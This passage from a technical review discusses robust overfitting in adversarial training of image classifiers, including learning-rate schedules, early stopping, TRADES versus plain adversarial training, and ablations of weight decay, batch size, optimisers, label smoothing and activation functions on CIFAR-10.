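The ImageNet fall is the largest, but it comes from a different kind of experiment. Rice and colleagues took a robust ResNet-50 that another group had released and went on training it at a learning rate of 0.001. Its robust accuracy rose from 33.6% to 37.3% and then fell to 14.5%, with a standard deviation of almost 9 points over the last five epochs. Clean accuracy fell by 13.5 points as well, so this network got worse at classification in general, which the CIFAR-10 network did not. (There was also a large fall on ImageNet under an ℓ2 limit. The table leaves it out because the paper gives three different values for that limit.)

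Other training methods overfit too. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy peaked at 46.3% and ended at 40.2% when training on FGSM examples, and fell from 55.0% to 49.4% with TRADES. Robust overfitting is different from catastrophic overfitting, the sudden collapse that can occur when training on one-step attacks. The collapse is visible on the training images under a stronger attack, whereas robust overfitting appears only on images the network hasn't trained on.

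These are all PGD results, but early stopping still seems to help under a stronger attack. Gowal and colleagues cite a robust accuracy of 53.42% under AutoAttack for the early-stopped WRN-34-20 of Rice and colleagues. The most similar network that Rice and colleagues trained to the end, a WRN-28-20, finished at 51.2% under PGD-10, and its accuracy under AutoAttack would be no higher. The early-stopped network therefore leads by at least 2 points, although its extra layers may account for part of that.

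### Changing the schedule

Since the peak comes right after a sudden drop in the learning rate, a gentler schedule might avoid the decline. Rice and colleagues tried four on a ResNet-18. One lowered the rate by 0.01 every 50 epochs over 500 epochs. Another lowered it in a straight line from 0.1 to 0.01 between epochs 100 and 150. The cyclic schedule raised it from zero to 0.2 and then brought it back to zero. The cosine schedule follows half a cosine wave from its starting value η₀ to zero at the last epoch T:

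$$\eta_t = \frac{\eta_0}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

With a starting rate of 0.1 and 200 epochs, this gives 0.05 at epoch 100 and about 0.015 at epoch 150.

All four schedules made the curves smoother, but robust overfitting still occurred and the peak was lower than with the stepped schedule. The cyclic schedule came closest to avoiding a late decline, because its best epoch was near the end. Extending it to 300 epochs made both the best and the final network worse.

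Rice and colleagues also tuned the stepped schedule. For the ResNet-18, the standard drop from 0.1 to 0.01 at epoch 100 gave a peak of 53.3%. Moving the drop to between epochs 60 and 90 changed the peak by less than a point. The size of the drop mattered more. Lowering the rate only to 0.05 gave 50.7%, and lowering it to 0.006 gave 54.0%. Each figure is the best test result from a training run, so a difference of half a point means little. In every case, the model overfit after the peak.

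A schedule can also hide robust overfitting by ending training before the overfitting develops. With FGSM training, 50 epochs of the cyclic schedule ended at 46.8%, about the same as the best checkpoint (saved copy of the weights) from the 200-epoch stepped run. The number of epochs had to be right, though, because the network learned too little with too few and overfitted with too many.

*Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (2024) describes a learning-rate bug that hid robust overfitting. An earlier method for a version of CIFAR-10 with very uneven class sizes had shown no robust overfitting, which was odd because the dataset is smaller than ordinary CIFAR-10. The method was described as dividing the learning rate by ten at epochs 60 and 70, but the published code divided it by ten at *every* epoch after 60 and by a hundred at every epoch after 75. By epoch 80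 the learning rate was about 10⁻²⁶, so the weights had effectively stopped changing and robust accuracy couldn't fall. With the schedule corrected, test robustness declined steadily after the first learning-rate drop, as it does on ordinary CIFAR-10. A flat learning curve is therefore evidence against overfitting only if the learning rate was still large enough to change the weights.

Gowal and colleagues compared schedules using a WRN-28-10, choosing the checkpoint on separate validation images and measuring robust accuracy with AutoAttack's PGD variants plus another multi-target attack:

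| Schedule | CIFAR-10 only | With 500,000 pseudo-labelled images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stepped | 50.80 | 58.41 |
| Cosine | 47.49 | 57.87 |
| Exponential | 47.73 | 56.56 |

The stepped schedule scores highest in both columns, but extra data reduces its lead over cosine from 3.3 points to about half a point. Gowal and colleagues preferred cosine when training networks larger than the WRN-28-10 with extra data. Its advantage was 0.24 points for a WRN-70-16 that also used weight averaging, which is about as much as repeated runs of the WRN-28-10 varied. They kept the stepped schedule for their large networks without extra data.

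Extra data weakens robust overfitting, which may be why it favours cosine. A schedule that produces a short peak in accuracy has less advantage if accuracy doesn't fall afterwards. Gowal and colleagues also point out that smoother schedules depend less on stopping at the right epoch. They don't rule out better schedules than the ones they tried, and the stepped schedule had the benefit of years of tuning on this kind of network.

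Lengthening the stepped schedule also stopped helping beyond a certain point. Without extra data, robust accuracy was 47.25% with a 50-epoch schedule, 49.89% with 100 epochs, 50.80% with 200 and 50.16% with 400. With extra data, it peaked at 58.41% with 400 epochs and was 1.4 points lower with 800. The longest run in each setting did worse even though Gowal and colleagues kept the best validation checkpoint from every run, so early stopping doesn't fully make up for a schedule that is too long.

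### Penalties on the weights and larger networks

The usual remedy for overfitting is to penalise large weights. An ℓ1 penalty adds the sum of the weights' absolute values to the loss, and an ℓ2 penalty, or weight decay, adds the sum of their squares. Rice and colleagues tried a range of strengths for each on a ResNet-18 and compared the results with early stopping, which gave 53.1%.

The best ℓ1 penalty ended at 47.0%. For the best ℓ2 penalty, the paper gives a final accuracy of 44.8% in one table and 48.6% in another. The second table also lists a fall of 8.8 points from a peak of 53.6%, which fits 44.8%. Either way, the penalty didn't replace early stopping. Stronger penalties removed the overfitting and made training and test accuracy equal, but only because the network did badly on both. Cutout and MixUp, which alter the training images, ended at 51.2% and 50.9%.

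Weight decay also affects when overfitting starts. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) found in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* that a WRN-34-10 learned faster with a smaller weight decay but began to overfit earlier. For the smaller values, they then moved the learning-rate drop from epoch 100 to epoch 40, just before overfitting would have started. Clean accuracy matched that of the larger weight decay, but robust accuracy remained lower. The larger weight decay therefore does more for robust accuracy than delay overfitting.

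In ordinary training, test accuracy often gets worse as a network grows, then improves once the network is large enough, a pattern known as double descent. Researchers have used it to explain why very large networks can train for a long time without harm. Longer training, like a larger network, lets a model fit the training data more closely, so one might expect robust accuracy to recover too if training continued, which would make early stopping unnecessary.

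Rice and colleagues tested this by training 28-layer wide ResNets of different widths. Final robust accuracy followed a double-descent curve, improving again beyond a width factor of about 5. But this didn't prevent robust overfitting, and at every width the best checkpoint was clearly better than the final one. With a width factor of 10, robust accuracy peaked at 56.8% and ended at 48.6%. Doubling the width raised these figures to 58.2% and 51.2%, which is still a fall of 7 points.

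### Stopping early without looking at the test set

Early stopping means saving checkpoints during training and keeping the one that does best. If researchers choose that checkpoint by its score on the test images, those images are no longer a fair test, because the highest of many scores is partly due to luck.

The proper way to choose a checkpoint is to hold out some training images. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, trained on the rest, and kept the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on those 1,000. Its robust accuracy on the test set was 53.1%, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set.

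In this experiment, therefore, choosing the checkpoint on the test set inflated the result by only 0.2 points. Using 1,000 validation images was enough, even though the sampling error of an accuracy near 53% on that many images is about 1.6 points. Every checkpoint is scored on the same images, so an unusually hard selection lowers all the scores together and hardly affects which one is highest. The validation curve also closely followed the test curve, and the decline to be detected was several points.

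The result comes from a single small network and covers only the choice among checkpoints from one run. Someone who also uses the test set to choose the learning rate, weight decay and training length has many more chances to pick a setting that scored well by luck. Selection also matters more when the curve is noisy. When Rice and colleagues added pseudo-labelled images, robust test accuracy varied by almost 10 points even after training accuracy had settled.

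Comparing one method's best checkpoint with another's last introduces a much larger error. On CIFAR-10, this alone could produce a difference of 8 points. Pang and colleagues collected the training settings of 21 methods and found that only two, TRADES and the method of Rice and colleagues, used early stopping. Training lasted from 30 to 300 epochs. Some methods stopped soon after a learning-rate drop, which has much the same effect as early stopping, while others continued for another hundred epochs. Differences between their published scores therefore partly reflect how far each network had overfitted.

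The attack used to select a checkpoint also matters because a weak attack could favour one with masked gradients. Gowal and colleagues selected checkpoints using 40-step PGD on 1,024 validation images and used their stronger attacks only for the final test.

### Does TRADES still beat plain adversarial training?

Rice and colleagues concluded from their learning curves that early stopping could match the gains of almost all recent improvements to adversarial training. Their main example was TRADES, whose designers had reported 56.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, much higher than earlier results for plain adversarial training.

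The published TRADES code lowered the learning rate at epoch 75 and stopped one epoch later, when robust accuracy was very close to its peak. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end of a longer schedule, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. When they stopped plain adversarial training early, it reached 57.7% under the same 20-step attack as in the TRADES paper, slightly above the published TRADES result. Under their own, somewhat stronger PGD attack, plain adversarial training scored 56.8% and their TRADES run 55.0%. Both of these scores come from the checkpoint in each run that did best on the test set.

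Pang and colleagues replied that early stopping couldn't be the whole explanation, because TRADES had used it too. Even without early stopping, plain adversarial training as run by Rice and colleagues was also much more robust than the original version by Mądry and colleagues. TRADES used a weight decay of 2 × 10⁻⁴, while Rice and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁴. The two setups also differed in how they started the PGD search and how they treated the network's normalisation layers while making adversarial examples.

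Pang and colleagues retrained a WRN-34-10 with TRADES, changing only the weight decay, from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁴. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 50.94% to 53.83%, while clean accuracy fell from 84.50% to 84.04%. With the other treatment of the normalisation layers, accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 2.3 points.

Which method scores higher depends on whether both use the same weight decay. On the same architecture, plain adversarial training with the larger weight decay scored 52.19%, which is 1.25 points above TRADES with the smaller value and 1.64 points below TRADES with the larger one. Rice and colleagues compared plain adversarial training at the larger value with TRADES at the smaller one, since the TRADES figures came from the original settings.

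Gowal and colleagues compared TRADES with plain adversarial training, using the same WRN-28-10, weight decay and validation-based early stopping. TRADES reached 51.91% robust accuracy and plain adversarial training reached 50.80%. The 1.1-point difference is almost five times the spread of ten repeated runs of plain adversarial training, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. However, TRADES was less accurate on unaltered images, with 82.74% against 84.85%.

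Their results also suggest why Rice and colleagues, who used only PGD, had seen no advantage for TRADES. Under 40 steps of PGD with a margin-based loss, the same two networks scored 53.85% (TRADES) and 53.87% (plain). TRADES led only under the stronger set of attacks, which lowered the plain network's score by 3.1 points and the TRADES network's by 1.9.

Because TRADES gives up some clean accuracy for robustness, a fair comparison should let plain training do the same. One way is to train with a larger ε than the one used for testing. The network then has to resist changes of up to 9.6/255, say, while the test still allows only 8/255. Gowal and colleagues tried this for both methods:

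| Method and training ε | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain, 8/255 | 84.85 | 50.80 |
| Plain, 8.8/255 | 82.13 | 51.65 |
| Plain, 9.6/255 | 83.60 | 51.81 |
| TRADES, 8/255 | 82.74 | 51.91 |
| TRADES, 8.8/255 | 82.93 | 52.80 |
| TRADES, 9.6/255 | 81.85 | 52.50 |

With ε = 9.6/255, plain training comes within 0.1 points of standard TRADES in robust accuracy and has higher clean accuracy. If TRADES is also trained with a larger ε, its lead returns to 1.0 point. Gowal and colleagues write in their main text that TRADES didn't benefit in the same way, but their appendix shows gains of 0.9 and 0.6 points. Their statement does hold with extra data, where raising ε to 9.6/255 improved plain training by 0.4 points and lowered TRADES by 0.8.

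Rice and colleagues were right that most of the apparent progress came from comparing an early-stopped method with one that had overfitted. Their stronger claim, that plain adversarial training is just as good, doesn't hold under stronger attacks and equal settings. TRADES still gains 1 to 2 points of robust accuracy, but loses a similar amount of clean accuracy. The gain is smaller than the effect of changing TRADES's weight decay.

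### Why does robust accuracy fall?

Researchers agree that robust overfitting happens but disagree about what causes it. The proposed causes, which aren't mutually exclusive, are the drop in the learning rate, memorisation of individual training images, and a loss surface that becomes too sharp.

*Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) treats adversarial training as a game between a trainer, which adjusts the weights, and an attacker, which adjusts the images. With suitable settings, the two balance and robust accuracy stays steady. Lowering the learning rate affects only the trainer, which can then fit finer details of the training images. These include "non-robust" features, patterns that go with the right label in the training set but that a small change to the image can destroy. The network memorises these patterns, and they fail on new images under attack.

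The evidence is that robust overfitting followed a change in the trainer's strategy, and that three ways of restoring the balance greatly reduced it. This fits the CIFAR-10 curves, where the decline begins soon after the first drop in the learning rate. But a drop isn't always necessary. On SVHN, Rice and colleagues started with a learning rate of 0.01, and the decline began before they lowered it, after the ninth epoch in the ℓ2 run. The released ImageNet network for the ℓ∞ limit also deteriorated while its learning rate was constant at 0.001. Rice and colleagues suggest that overfitting begins once the learning rate is below some threshold. If so, a drop matters because it takes the rate below the threshold, and a run that starts below it can overfit from early on.

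**Memorising difficult or mislabelled images** could do more damage in adversarial training than in ordinary training. Suppose a photograph of a cat is labelled "dog". An ordinary network can fit that label by making an exception for the one image, but an adversarially trained network must classify every image within 8/255 of the photograph as "dog". This larger exception can push the decision boundary closer to other cats. The network may still classify those cats correctly but be easier to fool with small changes to their images.

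If this is right, a smaller ε should cause less overfitting, because each exception takes up less space. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) has learning curves for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, 4/255, 6/255 and 8/255, and the decline is much weaker at 2/255 than at the larger limits. But a smaller ε also makes the task easier, so the curves don't show that memorisation is the cause. The paper looks for the cause in the features the network uses for each class, and cites Dong and colleagues (2022) for an explanation based on label noise.

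Two results from Rice and colleagues suggest that robust overfitting is linked to memorising the training images. At every network width, the best checkpoint fitted the adversarial training images less closely than the final one did. The steady decline in robust accuracy also largely disappeared when the network trained on half a million pseudo-labelled images, far more to memorise than the original 50,000.

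*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) compares the checkpoint at the robust peak with the last one to identify "forgotten" test images, which resisted attack at the peak but no longer do at the end. The last network still classifies these images correctly when they are unaltered, but its accuracy on them falls quickly as the allowed change grows. Accuracy on images that were robust at both checkpoints remains stable. The pattern was the same for both training methods in the comparison. The decision boundary has therefore moved closer to the forgotten images, which explains how clean accuracy can rise slightly while robust accuracy falls by 8 points. The paper attributes the forgetting to overfitting to noise in the training data, but comparing two checkpoints can only show which test images are affected. Showing that particular training images caused it would require removing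 or relabelling them.

**Sharp minima** are settings of the weights where a small change raises the loss steeply. The loss surface for new images differs slightly from the one for training images, so a network at a sharp minimum may do well on the training images and badly on new ones. The main evidence comes from deliberately flattening the loss surface. Adversarial weight perturbation, a 2020 method by Wu and colleagues, disturbs the weights as well as the images within each training step. According to Gowal and colleagues, this made the loss surface flatter and brought robust accuracy to 56.17% without extra data. They also cite work by Chen and colleagues, who linked weight averaging to a flatter surface and a smaller gap between training and test robustness. Both methods changed the whole training process, so flatness may be a by-product of whatever improved robustness.

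Sharpness alone also does not fully explain the shape of the curve. If sharpness simply increased during training, robust accuracy should fall steadily, with no jump after the learning-rate drop. *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) explains both the jump and the decline by combining sharpness with the learning rate.

Training uses random batches of images, so the weights never settle completely and instead jitter around some average position. Xu and Zhang describe them as a random distribution with covariance Σ, and derive an upper bound on the expected adversarial loss on new images. One term in the bound is

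$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H\Sigma) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i h_i\,\sigma_i^2$$

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the adversarial training loss, hᵢ is the curvature in the i-th of its principal directions, and σᵢ² is how much the weights vary in that direction. Jitter does little harm in a flat direction and a lot in a steep one.

For example, a single direction with a curvature of 20 and a variance of 0.01 (made-up numbers) contributes 0.1 to the bound. After the learning rate drops, the updates are smaller, so the variance shrinks. If it falls to 0.001, the contribution falls to 0.01, which corresponds to the sudden improvement. But the curvature grows as training continues. Once it reaches 200, the contribution is back at 0.1 even though the variance is still 0.001, which corresponds to the slow decline.

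Xu and Zhang estimated the curvature and gradient noise at each epoch of real training runs, and they report that the measurements support this sequence. Their mathematics makes the simplifying assumptions that the weights follow a bell-shaped distribution, or a mixture of several, and that the loss is close to quadratic around them. The result is also only an upper bound, which can rise even when the actual loss does not. Their account is best read as a description of how the learning rate and sharpness could work together, and memorisation could still be the reason the curvature keeps growing.

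In this analysis, adversarial weight perturbation works by suppressing the directions with the highest curvature. The experiments suggest that it may suppress them too strongly, which narrows the gap between training and test robustness but makes the training loss harder to reduce.

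## Changing one training setting at a time

The result of the comparison between TRADES and plain adversarial training depended on weight decay, a setting that few papers had treated as important. To find other settings with such an effect, a researcher has to train the same network many times, changing one setting each time. Two groups did this in 2020, both on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

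Pang and colleagues worked mainly with a ResNet-18 and a WRN-34-10. Their default is plain adversarial training with batches of 128 images, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, and a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴. Training lasts 110 epochs, and the learning rate starts at 0.1 and drops at epochs 100 and 105. With these defaults, accuracy under AutoAttack is 48.51% for the ResNet-18 and 52.19% for the WRN-34-10.

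Gowal and colleagues trained more than 150 networks, most of them variants of a WRN-28-10 that reaches 50.80% robust accuracy with default settings. Their final attack differs slightly from AutoAttack, but the results are close. One network scored 53.38% under their attack and 53.42% under AutoAttack, and another scored 59.47% and 59.53%, so the two groups' scores are comparable.

### How large a difference has to be

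Two runs with identical settings don't give the same score, because the initial weights, the order of the images and the starting points of PGD are all random. Gowal and colleagues trained their default network ten times and got a robust accuracy of 50.80 ± 0.23%. Clean accuracy varied more, at 84.85 ± 1.20%.

Pang and colleagues trained a TRADES network five times at each of two nearly identical limits, 8/255 and 0.031. The spread across runs was 0.10 points at one limit and 0.24 at the other, so five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. Training on one-step attacks can be noisier. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports spreads of 0.24 to 0.58 points over three runs under AutoAttack for the three one-step methods that didn't collapse at 8/255.

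If single runs vary by 0.23 points, the difference between two single runs varies by √2 times as much, or 0.33 points. A difference should be about twice that, 0.65 points, before luck is unlikely to explain it. This is the safer threshold for Pang and colleagues, who give no spread for their one-factor results. Gowal and colleagues compare each change with a ten-run average, so 0.5 points is enough for their results. Their changed networks also have a slight advantage, up to about 0.13 points, because they trained two networks for each setting and tested the one that did better on validation images.

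The more values of a setting a researcher tries, the more likely one is to score well by chance. If a setting has no effect and a researcher tries five values, the best will still score about 0.27 points above the average.

The choice of test images is another source of error. For an accuracy p measured on n images, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 50% accuracy, this is 0.5 points for the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images and 1.6 points for 1,000 images. It describes how much the score would change with a new set of images, and it looks large next to the gains that papers report. When two networks face the same images, though, much of this error cancels, as it did for checkpoints compared on one validation set. Only the images on which they disagree affect the difference. If network A alone gets b images right and network B alone gets c right, the standard error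 of the difference is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}$$

Suppose A scores 51% and B scores 50% on 10,000 images. If they had been tested on separate sets of that size, the standard error of the difference would be 0.71 points, and a one-point lead would be weak evidence that A is better. If they share the test set and disagree on 1,000 images, with A right on 550 and B right on 450, the standard error is 0.32 points, about a third of the lead. With only 1,000 test images and the same rate of disagreement, the standard error would be 1.0 point, and the lead would again be weak evidence.

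This calculation needs the result for each image, not just the two accuracies, and it compares only two particular sets of weights. A lead that holds up on new images could still disappear if someone retrained both networks, so the spread between runs is still the main standard for judging a training setting.

### Weight decay

The weight-decay penalty is (λ/2)‖w‖², so every update shrinks each weight w slightly:

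$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla L - \eta\,\lambda\, w$$

With a learning rate η of 0.1 and λ = 5 × 10⁻⁴, weight decay shrinks each weight by 0.005% per update. An epoch with batches of 128 has 391 updates, so over 100 epochs a weight that received no gradient would shrink to about 14% of its original size. With λ = 1 × 10⁻⁴, it would keep 68%.

Both values were in common use. Of the 21 methods whose settings Pang and colleagues collected, four used 1 × 10⁻⁴, nine used 2 × 10⁻⁴ and eight used 5 × 10⁻⁴. Rice and colleagues had tested weight decay too, but the smallest value in their search was 5 × 10⁻⁴, so they couldn't see what happens below it. The two ablation studies disagree about how much it matters there:

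| Weight decay | Pang and colleagues, WRN-34-10 | Gowal and colleagues, WRN-28-10 | Gowal and colleagues, with extra data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 45.74 | 53.58 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | – | 49.34 | 56.31 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 46.43 | 50.72 | 57.40 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 48.72 | – | – |
| 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 52.19 | 50.80 | 58.41 |
| 1 × 10⁻³ | – | 50.44 | 58.41 |
| 5 × 10⁻³ | – | 47.61 | 55.10 |

In Pang and colleagues' experiments, raising weight decay from 1 × 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁴ adds 5.8 points of robust accuracy, many times the noise. The gain on a WRN-34-20 is almost the same, from 47.58% to 53.26%. Clean accuracy on the WRN-34-10 stays between 85.87% and 86.14%, so someone who tuned weight decay on clean accuracy would have no reason to prefer the larger value.

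Gowal and colleagues gained a negligible 0.08 points from the same change. Neither paper explains the disagreement. The two groups used networks of different depths, as well as different code, training lengths and rules for choosing a checkpoint. An early start to robust overfitting doesn't fully explain the gap, since dropping the learning rate earlier didn't close it. Both studies support a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴, and Gowal and colleagues lost 5 points when they removed weight decay. The harm from using 1 × 10⁻⁴ seems to depend on the rest of the setup.

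Why would smaller weights help against attacks? Pang and colleagues plotted slices through the input space around individual images and found that a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴ left more room between the image and the decision boundary. Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, proposed a related measure. Take an image and an adversarial example made from it, and walk in a straight line from one to the other. The boundary's thickness is the length of the stretch on which the network is undecided, meaning that the difference between the two classes' probabilities lies between two chosen values α and β:

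$$\Theta = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|x_r - x_s\| \int_0^1 \mathbf{1}\{\alpha < g(x(t)) < \beta\}\, dt\right]$$

Here x_r and x_s are the two endpoints, x(t) is a point on the line between them, and g is the difference in probability.

Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with PGD on CIFAR-10, changing one setting at a time. More weight decay, an ℓ1 penalty, a larger initial learning rate, Cutout and early stopping all thickened the decision boundary. Networks with thicker boundaries had higher robust test accuracy and a smaller gap between training and test robustness. The average distance to the boundary, measured along the attack direction, didn't separate robust networks from less robust ones.

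For a linear classifier with two classes, the thickness is a constant divided by ‖w‖ (the constant is ln 7, or about 1.95, when α = 0 and β = 0.75). Halving the weights and the bias doubles the thickness but changes no prediction, so every adversarial example still works. Thickness can therefore increase without any gain in robustness. In the experiments, thickness and robustness were correlated in one kind of network, which isn't enough to establish that weight decay works by thickening the boundary.

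### Adaptive weight decay

A fixed λ has to suit the whole of training, although the gradients of the loss change a great deal along the way. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022), in *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, recompute it at every update so that the pull towards zero stays in a constant proportion to the gradient:

$$\lambda_t = \lambda_{\mathrm{awd}} \cdot \frac{\|\nabla L\|}{\|w_t\|}$$

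Adaptive weight decay smooths its value slightly over successive updates. With λ_awd = 0.022, a gradient of length 0.5 and weights of length 20 (made-up numbers), the weight decay is 0.00055. If the gradient grows to 1 and the weights shrink to 10, the decay rises to 0.0022. The penalty is therefore strongest when the network is making large changes to fit difficult images, and it weakens when the loss is flat.

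On a WRN-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10, the best fixed weight decay from a grid search gave 45.19% accuracy under AutoAttack, and adaptive weight decay gave 50.03%. Clean accuracy also rose, from 84.31% to 87.08%. The gain under AutoAttack was 4.6 points on CIFAR-100, 3.0 on Tiny ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes), 2.9 on SVHN and only 0.5 on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images.

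The CIFAR-10 gain is far larger than the noise, but the baseline is weak. Gowal and colleagues reached 50.80% on the same architecture with a fixed weight decay, more than the adaptive version achieved. Ghiasi and colleagues used a cosine learning-rate schedule, which scored 3.3 points lower than the stepped one in Gowal and colleagues' tests. They also trained on seven-step attacks instead of ten-step ones, held out 10% of the training images, and chose checkpoints with a three-step attack. Adaptive weight decay may mostly undo the overfitting this setup allows. It would have to beat a fixed value under the stepped schedule to show a benefit beyond that.

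Tuning also made a large difference in a control experiment on CIFAR-100, in which Ghiasi and colleagues switched to ASAM, an optimiser that looks for flat regions of the loss surface. Robust accuracy was 22.55% with the original fixed weight decay of 0.0005. A second search found a better fixed value, 0.0028, which gave 26.38%, while adaptive weight decay gave 29.54%. Retuning the fixed value accounted for more than half of the 7-point gap between the original setting and adaptive weight decay, but adaptive weight decay was still 3.2 points better than the retuned value.

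### Batch size and optimiser

With a fixed number of epochs, a larger batch means fewer updates. A batch of 512 gives a quarter as many updates per epoch as a batch of 128. The linear scaling rule compensates by making each update larger, so the learning rate for a batch of 512 is four times the rate for 128. Pang and colleagues tested batch sizes with and without this rule, but they measured robust accuracy only with PGD-10:

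| Batch size | ResNet-18, rate 0.1 | ResNet-18, scaled rate | WRN-34-10, rate 0.1 | WRN-34-10, scaled rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 | 51.31 | 52.48 | 54.69 | 54.86 |
| 128 | 53.58 | – | 56.60 | – |
| 256 | 52.20 | 52.52 | 52.90 | 56.09 |
| 512 | 50.69 | 53.36 | 50.17 | 55.49 |

Quadrupling the batch size while keeping the learning rate at 0.1 lowers the WRN-34-10's robust accuracy by 6.4 points. Scaling the rate with the batch recovers 5.3 of them. The drop again doesn't show in clean accuracy, which is 86.29% at a batch size of 512 with the unscaled rate and 86.07% at the default. Most of the apparent effect of batch size therefore comes from a learning rate that is too small for the batch.

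Gowal and colleagues, who also scaled the learning rate for larger batches, measured robust accuracy of 50.80% with a batch size of 128, 50.74% with 256, 51.68% with 512 and 50.60% with 1,024. The gain of 0.9 points at 512 exceeds the noise, but oddly there was no gain at 256 or 1,024. With extra data, robust accuracy rose with every increase in batch size, from 56.71% at 128 to 58.41% at 1,024.

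The choice of optimiser seems to matter a lot. Replacing SGD with Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight, lowered the AutoAttack accuracy of Pang and colleagues' ResNet-18 from 48.51% to 44.04% and that of their WRN-34-10 from 52.19% to 46.52%. AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient, did even worse, with 42.39% and 45.79%. Variants of SGD with Nesterov momentum or one of two forms of gradient centralisation, which subtracts the mean from each gradient, made no clear difference, staying within 0.6 points of the default.

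The result for AdamW probably has less to do with the optimiser than it seems. At each update, AdamW and SGD both shrink every weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay. Pang and colleagues ran AdamW with a learning rate of 0.0001, so if they kept the default weight decay, as the one-factor design implies, the shrinkage per update was a thousand times weaker than with SGD. That amounts to almost no weight decay, which lowered Gowal and colleagues' result with SGD by 5 points. The experiment shows that replacing SGD without retuning anything else is a bad idea, but not how well a tuned Adam or AdamW would do.

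### Label smoothing

In ordinary training the target probability is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. Label smoothing takes a share γ of that probability and spreads it equally over all classes, including the correct one. With γ = 0.1 and ten classes, the target is 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. A network that fits this target exactly gives the correct class a score ln 91, or about 4.5, above each of the others. Without smoothing, a bigger gap always lowers the loss. Pang and colleagues suggest that smoothing helps by keeping the network's confidence closer to its real accuracy, which is only 80–85% even on clean images.

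Label smoothing can also mask gradients, because a network can learn to hold its scores at a fixed gap all around a training image, which leaves the loss nearly flat. Pang and colleagues cite earlier work in which label smoothing without adversarial training seemed to give robustness, until other researchers used adaptive attacks or more steps. A gain under PGD is therefore not enough evidence. They attacked their smoothed ResNet-18 networks in several ways, including 1,000 steps of PGD with two different losses:

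| Smoothing γ | PGD-1000, cross-entropy | PGD-1000, margin loss | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 52.45 | 50.64 | 48.51 |
| 0.1 | 52.95 | 50.76 | 48.76 |
| 0.2 | 53.08 | 51.07 | 49.20 |
| 0.3 | 53.10 | 50.96 | 49.24 |
| 0.4 | 53.14 | 50.54 | 48.83 |

At γ = 0.2, robust accuracy rises by 0.4 to 0.7 points under all three attacks. At γ = 0.4, it still rises by 0.7 points under the cross-entropy attack but falls slightly under the margin-loss attack. Part of the apparent benefit of strong smoothing therefore depends on which loss the attack uses.

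Accuracy was 53–54% under one attack that uses no true gradients and about 62% under another, both much higher than under AutoAttack, so this warning sign of masking is absent. The largest gain under AutoAttack was 0.7 points on the ResNet-18 and 0.8 on the WRN-34-10.

Each of these is the best of four values, so luck could explain part of it. All eight smoothed networks beat their unsmoothed baseline under AutoAttack, but four networks share each baseline, so one baseline that scored low by chance would make all four look good. Gowal and colleagues, with a baseline averaged over ten runs, found no pattern. Robust accuracy was 50.26% at γ = 0.1 and 51.25% at γ = 0.2, below and above the default 50.80%. They also tried smoothing only the labels of pseudo-labelled images, where it should have helped with wrong labels, but all five values lowered robust accuracy by 0.3 to 0.8 points. If label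 smoothing has a real benefit, it is about half a point.

### Activation functions

Most robust networks use ReLU, which outputs x when x is positive and zero otherwise. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Softplus, ln(1 + eˣ), and SiLU, which multiplies x by the sigmoid of x, have slopes that change gradually. Xie and colleagues found on ImageNet that smooth functions improved robustness. They argued that a smoother network provides better gradients, which help the training attack find harder examples and also improve the weight updates.

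The CIFAR-10 results support this only in part. Softplus raised the robust accuracy of Pang and colleagues' ResNet-18 under PGD-10 from 53.58% to 54.30%, but GELU, another smooth function, lowered it to 52.21%. Under AutoAttack, Softplus added 1.4 points to a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES, but only 0.1 to a larger WRN-34-10 trained the same way and 0.5 to a WRN-34-10 with plain adversarial training. Pang and colleagues conclude that smooth functions help mainly when the network is small.

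They also suggest that activation functions with negative outputs do worse, based on ELU, CELU, SELU, tanh and leaky ReLU. But for all of these except leaky ReLU, they lowered the weight decay to 5 × 10⁻⁵ because the usual value gave much worse results. That comparison therefore changes both the activation function and the weight decay, and in their setup lowering the weight decay alone reduces accuracy by several points.

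Gowal and colleagues kept the weight decay fixed on their WRN-28-10:

| Activation | CIFAR-10 only | With extra data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 50.80 | 58.41 |
| SiLU | 51.40 | 59.54 |
| Leaky ReLU | 51.00 | 58.55 |
| GELU | 50.66 | 59.37 |
| Softplus | 50.61 | 57.83 |
| ELU | 49.20 | 56.48 |

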